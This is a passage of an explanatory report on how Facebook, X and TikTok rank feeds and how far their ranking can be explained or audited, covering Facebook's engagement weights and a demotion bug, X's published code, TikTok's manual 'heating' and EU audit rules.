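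When someone opens Facebook, the software gathers the posts that could appear, usually more than a thousand. It checks them for content the company wants to hold back, and a small, fast model then cuts the list to about 500. Larger neural networks predict the chance that the user will like each remaining post, comment on it and so on. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, explain that these predictions can favour different posts, so Facebook combines them into one score. The software sorts the posts by score, then adjusts the order to avoid, for instance, showing several videos in a row.

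Social Media Today quotes Facebook's formula for the score, which in simplified form is:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. For example, a like might have a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 30.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1% | 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.50 |
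| B | 5% | 3% | 0.05 × 1 + 0.03 × 30 = 0.95 |

Post B comes first, although the user is four times as likely to like post A. If the weight of a comment were below 7.5, A would come first. Anyone with the weights and the four predictions could explain this order in a sentence. It is much harder to explain why the predicted chance of a comment on B is 3 per cent, because neural networks compute that figure from thousands of features.

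### The weights Facebook chose

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. The company decided to rank posts by a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which gave points to the ways people responded to one another. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points from an internal note of December 2017:

| Interaction | Points |
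|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no text added | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) gives the value of a reply to an event as 30 points, but its other figures agree. A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook could multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger therefore still earned 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like, whether it was sympathetic or insulting.

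Facebook's staff had just over a month to choose these numbers. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and used experiments to predict how much people would post after receiving more likes or comments. Many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare with a few words added earned 30 points. Jenna Burrell, who had distinguished the three forms of opacity in 2016, told Metz that the research looked limited because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

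Facebook announced the change in January 2018. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, wrote that the feed would favour posts that started conversations, and warned publishers and businesses that they might lose traffic. He gave no ranking weights. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. According to the internal documents, Facebook was also motivated by the fear that users who interacted less would eventually leave.

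The company had also been vague about how much weight it gave reaction emojis. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2017 the company told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", although they counted five times as much.

### What staff expected and what they found

Before the launch, at least one employee asked whether the weight on reactions would fill the feed with controversy, according to a news report carried by Canal Meio. The employee wrote that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, whereas one about a political figure punching another would collect angry faces and so reach more people. Colleagues answered that this was possible, but nobody had worked out how large the effect would be or how publishers would respond.

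In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were now doing best. One BuzzFeed list about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts on self-care and animals struggled. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year, but Facebook's researchers took the complaint seriously. According to a memo that November, posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. That pattern alone doesn't prove that the ranking was responsible, because an upsetting story can attract both comments and clicks however posts are ranked.

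Political parties gave more direct evidence. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties might prefer to blame Facebook for their negative campaigning, but their accounts are what one would expect if they had noticed which posts the new weights favoured.

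Outsiders could see some of the change's effects without knowing the weights. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on subjects such as abortion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages.

### What A/B tests can and cannot show

Facebook had tested the new measure on some of its users three times before launch. In an A/B test, a company randomly divides users into two groups, gives each group a different version of a system and compares the results. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. The test works even if nobody understands the models, so it is one of the best ways to find out how a ranking change affects users.

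A test on a small share of users is much less useful for predicting how publishers will respond. If 1 per cent of users get a ranking that rewards arguments, a newspaper still reaches 99 per cent of its readers under the old ranking, so it has no reason to write angrier headlines. The test measures how people react to existing posts. Once the company gives everyone the new ranking, publishers start to write for it. Keeping a few users on the old ranking does not fully solve the problem, because they also see the posts that publishers write for the new one.

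Aggregate figures can hide an effect concentrated in a small share of posts. According to a 2020 document that Merrill and Oremus describe, users clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry faces would have added only about 3 per cent as many points as the likes. They would hardly change a measure of total activity, but Facebook found that they were much more frequent on political and health posts containing misinformation.

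Someone also has to decide which measure matters most. Tests in August 2018 showed that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. The company had already found in April that the change was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones. TechYes' *Getting people to share more with their friends isn't always worthwhile* describes a later experiment that led users to post more of their own material but lowered both the time they spent on Facebook and their MSI score.

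Even the effect on time spent is uncertain. Facebook's *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020) claims that the 2018 change cut time spent by 50 million hours a day, and Hagey and Horwitz also saw documents that reported a fall. But Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose. The accounts may refer to different periods or comparisons.

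### Changing the weights, and Facebook's reply

Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four in 2018. In 2019 staff proposed lower weights for some reactions, but the company kept them equal, partly because it was reluctant to value one emotion less than another. It cut the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes in 2020, and in September that year it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before.

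Another proposal concerned a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook removed the boost for political and health posts in the spring of 2020, after tests showed that this reduced false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not introduce it if it noticeably reduced MSI. By then, the disagreement was about what to give up for a calmer feed, and more knowledge of the models would not have settled it.

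The company rejected the press's account. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and said that some fixes had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. Facebook's memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, argued that the 2018 change was based on research into well-being. It conceded that users had become more likely to see posts from relatives or old classmates with extreme views, but argued that one platform's ranking cannot explain political polarisation, which had been growing in the United States for decades.

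That last argument addresses a broader charge than the one in the documents, which was that the ranking rewarded angry posts. Experiments during the 2020 American election give it some support. One study listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* found that reshares spread political news without detectably changing people's opinions. In Fortune (2023), Clegg said the studies showed little evidence that the platforms' key features alone caused harmful polarisation. But like Facebook's own tests, experiments that alter the feeds of selected users can't show how a ranking changes what parties and publishers post.

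Under the three-question test, Facebook could always have explained why a comment counted for more than a like, because its own staff had chosen the weights. The company kept them secret, saying people might use them to game the ranking. Telling Mashable that reactions counted "a little more" was worse than silence, because it would have misled any publisher who believed it. It was deliberate concealment only if the person who gave the answer knew the real figure.

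In January 2018, nobody could have said how publishers and parties would adapt, even with full disclosure, because that depended on decisions other people had yet to make. By April 2019, Facebook's researchers had substantial evidence about what had happened, but the public did not see it until 2021 because Facebook had kept it secret.

### The fault of 2021–22

Facebook lowers a post's score to hold it back without deleting it, a practice it calls demotion. In the example above, halving post B's score to 0.475 puts it just below post A. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that demotion could fail even when the software worked as intended, because scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, according to Merrill and Oremus, but a few posts scored as much as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top.

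The failure that began in October 2021 involved a programming fault. The first public account, The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), draws on an internal report that circulated at the company in March 2022. Engineers had noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The system was supposed to demote posts from accounts that had repeatedly spread false claims, but views of those posts rose by as much as 30 per cent. The system also failed to demote some posts that probably contained nudity or violence, and some from Russian state media. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the fault on 11 March. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years.

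The size of the problem is disputed. The internal report called it a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all feed views to possible risk. Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company, Meta, confirmed that demotion had worked inconsistently on five occasions but said the effects were small and temporary. According to TechHQ, he also said that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug and that it affected very few views because most posts are not eligible for demotion.

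Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 views pass through the faulty part of the system, but only 20 of those are views of posts that it should have demoted. If the fault raises those 20 views by 30 per cent, it puts half of all views at risk but adds only six. Meta's statements do not include the figures needed to tell how closely this example matches what happened.

### Why the cause was hard to find

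The statements also do not identify the failed component, so the following example of how a small fault can spread is hypothetical. Suppose the software that marks post B for demotion works, but the mark sometimes fails to reach the software that calculates the score. B then keeps its full score of 0.95 and appears above A. More people see B and comment on it. Because the models use those comments to predict further comments, the predicted chance of a comment rises from 3 to 4 per cent and B's score rises to 1.25. If the mark then starts reaching the scoring software again, B's score is halved to 0.625, which is still above A's 0.50.

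An engineer who looks at post B at that point finds that the demotion is working correctly and the prediction is reasonable, since people are commenting. The post ranks high because of an earlier fault that has since stopped. A surge of misinformation might also come from a news event, an organised campaign or a newly trained model, and the engineer has to rule these out. With 100 models, there are 4,950 pairs that might be affecting each other.

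An A/B test does not reveal a fault that both groups share. The bug had no visible effect when it entered the software in 2019, so even a test of the change that introduced it might not have detected it. Engineers can also use tests to diagnose a fault, by switching off a suspected component for some users and checking whether the problem disappears. But they first have to suspect the right component, and an intermittent fault may not occur during the test.

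To find the missing demotion from logs, an engineer needs the post's score before and after each step, and the marks the post carried at the time. A log of final scores would only show post B at 1.25, which could be a normal score for a popular post. With more than a thousand candidate posts for each of two billion people, one visit by everyone would produce over two trillion sets of these records, so keeping them all would be very expensive. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a document in which an employee laments the loss of an internal tool that helped staff understand why a given post ranked where it did.

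A simpler check would compare the number of posts marked for demotion with the number whose scores fell. Like the control that Knight Capital lacked, this check could raise an alarm before anyone understood the fault. It would not have caught the problem with unlimited scores, because the system did cut those scores but the posts stayed at the top anyway.

Between October and March, nobody at Facebook could explain the surge, so the company had no explanation to withhold. People with access to the system eventually traced the surge to a software bug, so the system was not inherently opaque, however many models were involved. But Facebook did keep the problem secret. It knew from October that demotion might be failing, and the public found out only when The Verge published the leaked report on 31 March. The Verge saw no sign that anyone had caused the fault on purpose.

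Outsiders had little chance of noticing the fault. Meta publishes a quarterly report on the most widely viewed posts, but an account can gain 30 per cent more views and still be far too small to appear in it. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in a system of this size and asked how the public would even know about them.

### How Meta describes its ranking now

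In March 2026, Meta described the feed online as using thousands of signals and more than 100 prediction models. It sorted the most frequently used models into three groups by how well they indicate that a user will value a post. The first group includes the chances that the user will share a post or spend time viewing it. The second includes the chance of a comment, which earned 30 points in 2018. A prediction that the user will react angrily now lowers a post's position.

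The description gives no weights, so a reader could not use it to predict which of two posts would rank higher. It also gives few details of the signals used for demotion, to avoid helping people evade them. Meta says it checks its predictions partly by asking users whether a post was worth their time, and that it continues to test and adjust the ranking. The company runs these checks itself, although the European Union's platform rules now add outside audits. Users have had a "Why am I seeing this post?" button since 2019. *Why Am I Seeing This?* (Sethuraman, 2019) introduced it as Facebook's first explanation of ranking inside the app.

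Researchers without access to Facebook's ranking system have to infer changes to it from what users do. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) uses nearly a decade of data on reactions to news posts. Such data can reveal a large overall shift, but attributing it to a particular ranking change is harder. Facebook often introduces changes gradually and around major events such as elections, when people's interest in news is also changing. User behaviour and the ranking also affect each other.

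## X's published ranking code

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed, first in March 2023 and in several versions since, whereas Meta keeps Facebook's ranking code and current weights private. Outsiders can search X's code for rules that favour particular people and judge how much it helps them understand why one post ranks above another.

### The 2023 release

Elon Musk released the code on 31 March 2023, five months after he bought Twitter. Robison (2023) reported in Fortune that Musk presented the release as radical transparency and as a way to enlist volunteers to improve the ranking. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, quote his promise that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". In its *Liveblog* (2023) of the release, the software company Sourcegraph counted 322,724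 lines of code in 4,541 files.

*Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), a post by Twitter's engineers, describes a system that fetched candidate posts, ranked them and filtered the result. According to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the software gathered about 1,500 posts for each visit, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A small model shortened the list, and a large neural network then used several thousand features to predict how likely the user was to take actions such as liking or replying to each remaining post. Each post's score was a weighted sum of these predictions, as at Facebook.

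CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, thought a readme file listing the weights was probably the most important discovery. The figure below for reports comes from the newsletter helloai.

| Predicted action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then responds to | 75 |
| Report to the moderators | about −369 |

With these weights, a reader could work out things that Twitter had never announced. For example, if the model predicted a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply, a post would score 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32. Adding a 0.1 per cent chance that the user would report the post would lower the score by 0.37, to just below zero.

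The reader could not work out where the 2 per cent came from. Twitter withheld the network's trained weights and the data behind them, saying it wanted to protect users' safety and privacy. It also left out its advertising code and most of the settings it ran with, according to an ecosyste.ms guide to the release. Twitter published the code for training a model to detect abusive posts, but not the trained model.

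### Musk's label and the boosts for paying users

Readers soon found a label in the code, "author_is_elon", that marked posts by Musk. Similar labels marked posts by Democrats, Republicans and "power users". Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to count how many posts of each kind people saw, so they would notice if a ranking change accidentally favoured one group. The company then deleted the labels. The engineers' explanation is plausible, since a company that wants to avoid bias needs such counts, and a label can exist without affecting a post's score.

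Platformer had made a more serious allegation that February, reporting that engineers had boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got more views than his. Musk called the report bogus. The March release could not show who was right, because engineers could have removed such a boost before publication or kept it in settings that Twitter did not publish.

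View counts collected from outside X also leave it unclear whether the ranking changed. In the comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, one reader cited research that found views of Musk's posts rose by 138 per cent after he endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. Another replied that the endorsement was major news, so his posts might have spread just as far under an unchanged ranking.

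The code did clearly show that paying users got special treatment. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 versions multiplied the score of a blue-checkmark subscriber's post by 4 for the author's followers and by 2 for everyone else. In a follower's feed, a subscriber's post that the model scored at 0.2 would rise to 0.8 and appear above a non-subscriber's post at 0.7. The boosts were hand-written rules, so researchers could find them without the trained model.

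### Where the trail ends in the 2025 code

In September 2025 X added about 65,000 lines to its published code and removed about 3,000, leaving roughly 615,000. Bekavac and Mayer started with the part that assembles a user's feed and traced each decision back to the code, model or data behind it, instead of trying to read the whole repository. They also checked whether each piece of code could still run when a feed was assembled, because X had left old components in place. Without that check, they would have mistaken 36 settings in abandoned code for missing parts of the current system. One of these settings let posts by verified authors skip a filter.

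The paper sorts the components by how much the code revealed. For some, the code included both the rule and its numbers. For others, it included the rule but X set the numbers elsewhere, or it only called an outside service, or it gave only a name. The paper's example is a reply written by a paying user and shown to someone who does not follow that user.

1. The reply must be less than 48 hours old. The rule and the number are both in the code.
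2. The software looks up whether the author has paid, and passes the answer to the ranking model.
3. The model, which runs on a service outside the release, predicts the chances of 15 actions.
4. The software combines these predictions using weights that the code sets to 0.0. Anyone who ran the formula with those values would get a score of zero for every post, so the real weights must come from somewhere else.
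5. The software multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56 per cent of it. X can change both numbers while the system is running.

The explicit boosts for paying authors no longer run in this version. But the ranking model still receives their status as an input, so it could have learned to favour or disfavour them. If a programmer deletes a multiplier of 4, readers can confirm the change in the code, but they cannot confirm from this code that a learned preference has gone.

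In all, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on something X had not published. Several involve Grok, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. When X switches this part of the system on, Grok labels posts as spam, violent or low quality, among other things, and filters can remove posts based on some of those labels. The published code includes the filters but not Grok's instructions or the definitions of its labels. To explain a past decision, an auditor would need both of these and the label that X stored at the time, because a language model may label the same post differently on a second attempt.

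One of Grok's labels records a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics and it does not affect recommendations. This resembles the explanation for the Musk label, and here the auditors could check it against the available code. They found no filter, model input or scoring rule that used the political label. They did find code that could log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user saw, but could not tell whether other X software reads those logs.

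### The 2026 code and its transformer

In January 2026 X published a different system in a new repository. X says the system ranks every post with a Grok-based transformer, a neural network that reads a sequence, here the user's recent actions in order. PPC Land, an advertising news site, quotes X as saying it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (rules of thumb written by programmers). The code was also much shorter, at just under 10,000 lines in about 100 files, according to AlternativeTo's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*.

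Hand-made features take a lot of code. The older system, for example, gave each account a reputation score based on who followed it. Programmers had to write code to analyse the network of followers, convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100, store it, fetch it for each post and pass it to the model. Hundreds of other features needed similar code. The transformer needs code to turn past actions and candidate posts into lists of numbers and multiply them by the weights, and this code doesn't get longer as the model learns more patterns.

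In simplified form, a transformer compares a candidate post with each of the user's past actions and gives each pair a matching score. It converts the scores into shares of attention, in proportion to e raised to the power of each score. Suppose the candidate is about cycling, and the user has recently liked a cycling post, replied to a political one and watched a cooking video. If the matching scores are 2, 0 and 0, the cycling post gets 79 per cent of the attention and the others get nearly 11 per cent each. A real model repeats this step many times, using the results of each round as inputs to the next. The published code contains the formula, but the matching scores depend on the trained weights, so someone who has read all 10,000 lines knows how the model calculates but can't tell which posts it will favour.

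On 13 August 2026 X added its filters, more of its settings and the weights for different actions to the published code, making it 10 to 15 times larger, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. A reply now counted for 5 points instead of 13.5. Copying a post's link to share it counted for about 20, or 40 times as much as a like, according to Social Media Today's summary of the weights. X did not publish the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that people could use them to evade moderation.

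### Looking for concepts inside the model

If the reasons are in the weights, researchers need a way to read them. One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's internal activity. Suppose that at some point the recommender represents a user's history as a list of 64 numbers. Any one of those numbers usually plays a part in many unrelated patterns. The autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary:

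h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here h is the original list, b is a fixed starting point, each d is a dictionary entry, and training pushes most of the a's to zero. Researchers then look at which histories activate a given entry. If the entry is active almost only for people who have been watching horror films, they may label it "horror".

Klenitskiy and co-authors tried this in 2025 on a transformer that recommends items from a user's history. The dictionary entries were easier to interpret than the model's own numbers, and each was more likely to correspond to a single concept. The researchers could also change the recommendations by turning entries up or down, which is better evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the model uses those entries.

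The method would still leave gaps in an explanation of one ranking. The dictionary reproduces the original numbers only approximately, so it may leave out part of the reason for the ranking. People choose the labels after looking at examples, so an entry labelled "horror" might actually respond to films released in October. Knowing that the model detected a user's interest in horror also does not explain why one horror film ranked above another. To use the method on X's feed, researchers would need the trained weights of the model that X is running, as well as its code.

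### Whether X runs what it publishes

Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said in August 2026 that anyone could now look at the ranking code the platform uses every day. Before the release, X let outside researchers train and run its scoring model, and they succeeded, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Their test shows that the scoring code works, but not that X's servers use the same code with the same settings. A copy trained on different data would also rank posts differently.

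Published code also goes out of date. In March 2023 Musk said that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantial updates to the first repository, in July 2023 and September 2025. In August 2025 Amnesty International (2025) used the public code to assess X's part in spreading false claims before the racist riots in Britain in summer 2024. The latest substantial update then available dated from a year before the riots, and nobody outside X could say how much the ranking had changed in between.

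With the August 2026 release, X began testing a page where some users can download the labels it has applied to their accounts and posts in the past month. From this page, users could learn that a label had reduced a post's reach, which they could not learn from the code alone. But if the label came from one of X's private Grok systems, they still would not learn what in the post had triggered it.

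X could let outsiders check the ranking itself by releasing a sample of real requests, each with the model's inputs, its predictions and the final order of posts. Researchers with the trained model could then recalculate the scores and see whether they matched. The sample would contain private information about users, so X would probably have to use only data from volunteers or share it only with auditors bound by confidentiality.

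### Rebuilding the ranking to test a change

Code can be useful even when it does not exactly match the running system. Li and Gao used the 2023 release to simulate the feed, trained their own prediction model on posts about the 2024 American election, and asked whether the scoring formula helped misinformation spread. They could not check every claim, so they judged each post by the credibility of the websites it linked to.

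They suspected that a weighted sum lets likes and retweets, which take one click, make up for a lack of replies and comments. Among posts with the same total engagement, those linking to unreliable sites got fewer replies than those linking to reliable ones. On average, replies made up 33 per cent of all replies, retweets and quotes for posts linking to unreliable sites, compared with 46 per cent for posts linking to reliable sites.

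Of 2,083 sets of weights tried in the simulation, about three quarters widened the gap in exposure between unreliable and reliable sources, compared with the published weights. A different formula, which lowered a post's score if the model predicted few replies and quotes, reduced the unreliable posts' share of exposure by up to about 8 per cent. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply by more than half but had almost no effect on the order of posts in the simulation.

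Researchers needed the published formula to simulate X's ranking, since no outsider could have run these comparisons on X itself. The simulated feed only approximates the real one. The most-seen tenth of posts received 82.5 per cent of all exposure in the simulation, compared with 98.1 per cent in the real data. The researchers also used their own prediction model, so the results concern the scoring formula more than anything X's network had learned.

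### Experiments that did not need the code

Other researchers have studied X's feed by changing or recording what people see. In an audit published in 2025, Milli and co-authors compared the posts Twitter's ranking showed users with those a chronological feed would have shown, and asked the users what they thought of both. The ranking favoured emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the angry and hostile content but might have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

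*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes a larger experiment that tested effects on political opinions. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to either the "For you" feed, which X ranks, or the chronological "Following" feed for seven weeks. Participants answered surveys before and afterwards. The researchers also used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that each feed showed.

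People switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. These shifts are modest, at 0.12 and 0.08 of a standard deviation, but the experiment lasted only seven weeks. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, notes that the experiment found no effect on which party people said they supported.

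Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect, and the recorded posts suggest why. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and fewer from traditional news outlets. Participants began to follow conservative activists they saw there and kept following them after the ranking was switched off, so their chronological feeds had changed too. Some of the experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also moved users to a chronological feed. Their results call for caution, because switching off a ranking may not reveal its effects if it has already changed whom people follow.

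Random assignment makes the Nature study strong evidence that the ranking caused these changes, but it is much weaker evidence of how. The ranking might have favoured conservative activists because people replied to them more, because the model had learned something about their audience, or because more of them had paid for a checkmark and received the boost in the 2023 code. The experiment did not vary these factors separately, and it cannot explain why a particular participant saw a particular activist's post third in her feed.

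A study published in August 2026 found that X's feed put engagement above users' values and showed more "ragebait" to people who called themselves Democrats, though the reason was unclear (404 Media, 2026). Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded with an explanation. He said the largest cause had been the model's prediction of replies, and that the company knew angry replies were making people see more of such posts. He said X had reduced the problem in July by making that prediction count 15 times as much for posts by friends. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes his claim of a large improvement, but the article's writer had not noticed one.

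Bier's account suggests that X's staff had for some time been able to explain the general pattern but had not told users. Under the three-question test, that part of the opacity was secrecy, even though it may have been hard for anyone to find out why a particular post ranked where it did. His account also raises a doubt about Li and Gao's proposed formula, which treats a reply as a sign of thought, because rewarding replies might promote arguments while reducing links to unreliable websites.

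### The case for and against publishing

The strongest argument for publishing the code is that it can expose special treatment written into the rules. Bekavac and Mayer could name the multiplier for paying users because it was in the code. An outsider who compared only the reach of paying and non-paying users would have had to rule out that paying users write more popular posts.

Finding a boost in code that the system uses is good evidence that X built one, but not finding one proves little when settings, models and label lists are kept outside that code. A company could publish its code honestly and still leave people with more confidence than the code justifies. Musk wrote in August 2026 that transparency builds trust, but the public could not use the release to check whether anyone's posts, including his own, receive extra weight in the running system.

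Companies also say that people will use published rules to game the ranking, which is why Facebook kept its weights secret. People do try. After the January 2026 release, VentureBeat (2026) advised businesses to have employees respond to company announcements within ten minutes to "artificially spike the velocity signal". The same article says that in 2023 an author's replies to comments seemed to be a "cheat code" for visibility, which is consistent with the 75 points in the readme file. Authors who answer their readers do little harm, but coordinated employees make a post look more popular than it is. The risk is greater for moderation rules, since a spammer who knew what triggers a label could write posts that fall just below the threshold. X published the weights for likes and replies but not its Grok moderation systems, which roughly matches this difference in risk.

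X could publish some of what is missing fairly safely. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that X mark which code is in use, release the settings used in the live system and date each version to match that system. A regulator could use their list of gaps to decide what to request from the parts that X can reasonably keep private. For example, an inspector could check whether paying still helps an author's posts by requesting the model's scores for the same posts with the author's paid status switched on and off.

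## TikTok's manual promotion and outside inspection

X has published much of its ranking code, but TikTok keeps its own private. People outside the company have to rely on its descriptions of the feed or on inspectors it allows in. In January 2023 Forbes reported that those descriptions had omitted a practice employees called "heating". Staff at TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, could choose a video and push it into users' feeds until it reached a set number of views.

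### What users were told about the feed

In *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit described how the main feed, For You, normally works. As on Facebook and X, learned models rank a pool of candidates, here by how much each video is likely to appeal to the user. TikTok (2022) gave the public roughly the same account in December 2022, a month before the Forbes report, when it introduced a "Why this video" button and explained that it ranked videos by a combination of factors based on the user's activity in the app. This was a fair summary of most recommendations, but not of videos chosen by employees. In a guide dated November 2023, TikTok (2023) still described the feed as "a stream of videos curated to your interests".

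Forbes relied on internal documents and six current and former employees. One document, the "MINT Heating Playbook", put heated videos at around 1 to 2 per cent of daily video views, according to Search Engine Land. Staff used heating to attract influencers and brands into partnerships with TikTok. Forbes also reported that some employees had misused it to promote their own accounts or those of people they knew.

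TikTok replied that it promoted some videos to make the feed more varied and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said that only a few people, all in the United States, could approve promotion there, and that promoted content made up about 0.002 per cent of videos in For You feeds. Search Engine Journal contrasted this with the playbook's figure.

The two figures differ by a factor of 500 to 1,000, but they may measure different things. TikTok's statement does not make clear whether it counted each video once or every time it appeared in a feed. If it counted each video once, both figures could be true, with one video in 50,000 heated and receiving 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. If it counted every appearance, the figures conflict, unless heating was much rarer in the United States than elsewhere. Someone who watched 200 videos a day would see two to four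 heated ones daily by the playbook's figure, but only about one every eight months by TikTok's.

The company had a commercial reason not to disclose heating. EMARKETER's *TikTok 'heating' revelation suggests the platform isn't as algorithmically driven* called the practice a form of editorial oversight on a platform whose algorithm had become part of its brand. Under the three-question test, this looks like deliberate concealment. Staff could explain why they had chosen a video, and the company had a manual on heating while telling users that their own activity determined what they saw. No public evidence shows what the people who wrote those descriptions for users knew. They might have considered heating to be marketing that affected too few videos to mention.

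TikTok also disclosed in the 2024 court case that a person reviewed each video before the company promoted it, and that reviewers in the United States handled videos promoted there. A separate American subsidiary had to approve any decision to promote or hold back a video in that country. The court found that TikTok used these decisions for "commercial or other goals".

### Explaining a heated video and an ordinary one

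TikTok staff can briefly explain why they heated a video. For example, a partnerships manager might have chosen a singer's video on 3 March and set a target of 500,000 views because TikTok wanted the singer to post more often. The manager could give that reason from memory, and an auditor could check it against a record of the request.

Suppose the next video in the feed shows someone restoring an old chair. The models predicted that the user would watch it for 21 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for the video ranked below it. An engineer could report those numbers, and might find that the prediction drops when she removes the user's last ten woodworking videos from the input. But no employee chose the chair video, and the prediction comes from learned weights, so the engineer faces the mismatch with human reasoning that Burrell described.

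Heating can also affect recommendations after it stops. Suppose the singer's 500,000 heated views bring in 40,000 likes. If the models use likes as an input, the video may then score higher for people the manager never meant to reach. To explain those later views, an engineer would need the record of the heating and a way to rerun the models without the likes it produced.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

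The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms, in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. Platforms must also describe any options users have to change those parameters.

A list of parameters describes how a ranking behaves in general, so TikTok could truthfully state that viewing time counts for more than likes without explaining why the chair video came first. It is also unclear whether Article 27 would require a platform to mention heating. If employees choose 1 or 2 per cent of what people watch, a lawyer could argue that their choices are not among the most significant criteria, even though those choices are the main reason users see the videos they pick.

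Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Zornetta (2026) examines the auditors' role in verifying platforms' transparency alongside the Act's other tools.

Article 40 also lets regulators demand data from a very large platform and require it to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender system. Researchers approved by a regulator can request private data to study systemic risks, such as effects on elections or children's health. According to Gjorgjiev (2026), the EU adopted the detailed rules for these requests in 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

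These powers would let a regulator ask TikTok for a list of heated videos and the reason for each. However, the regulator would first have to know or suspect that heating existed, or write a request broad enough to include it. Before January 2023, a regulator who asked only how the models ranked videos could have received a complete and accurate answer that did not mention heating.

### What the audits covered

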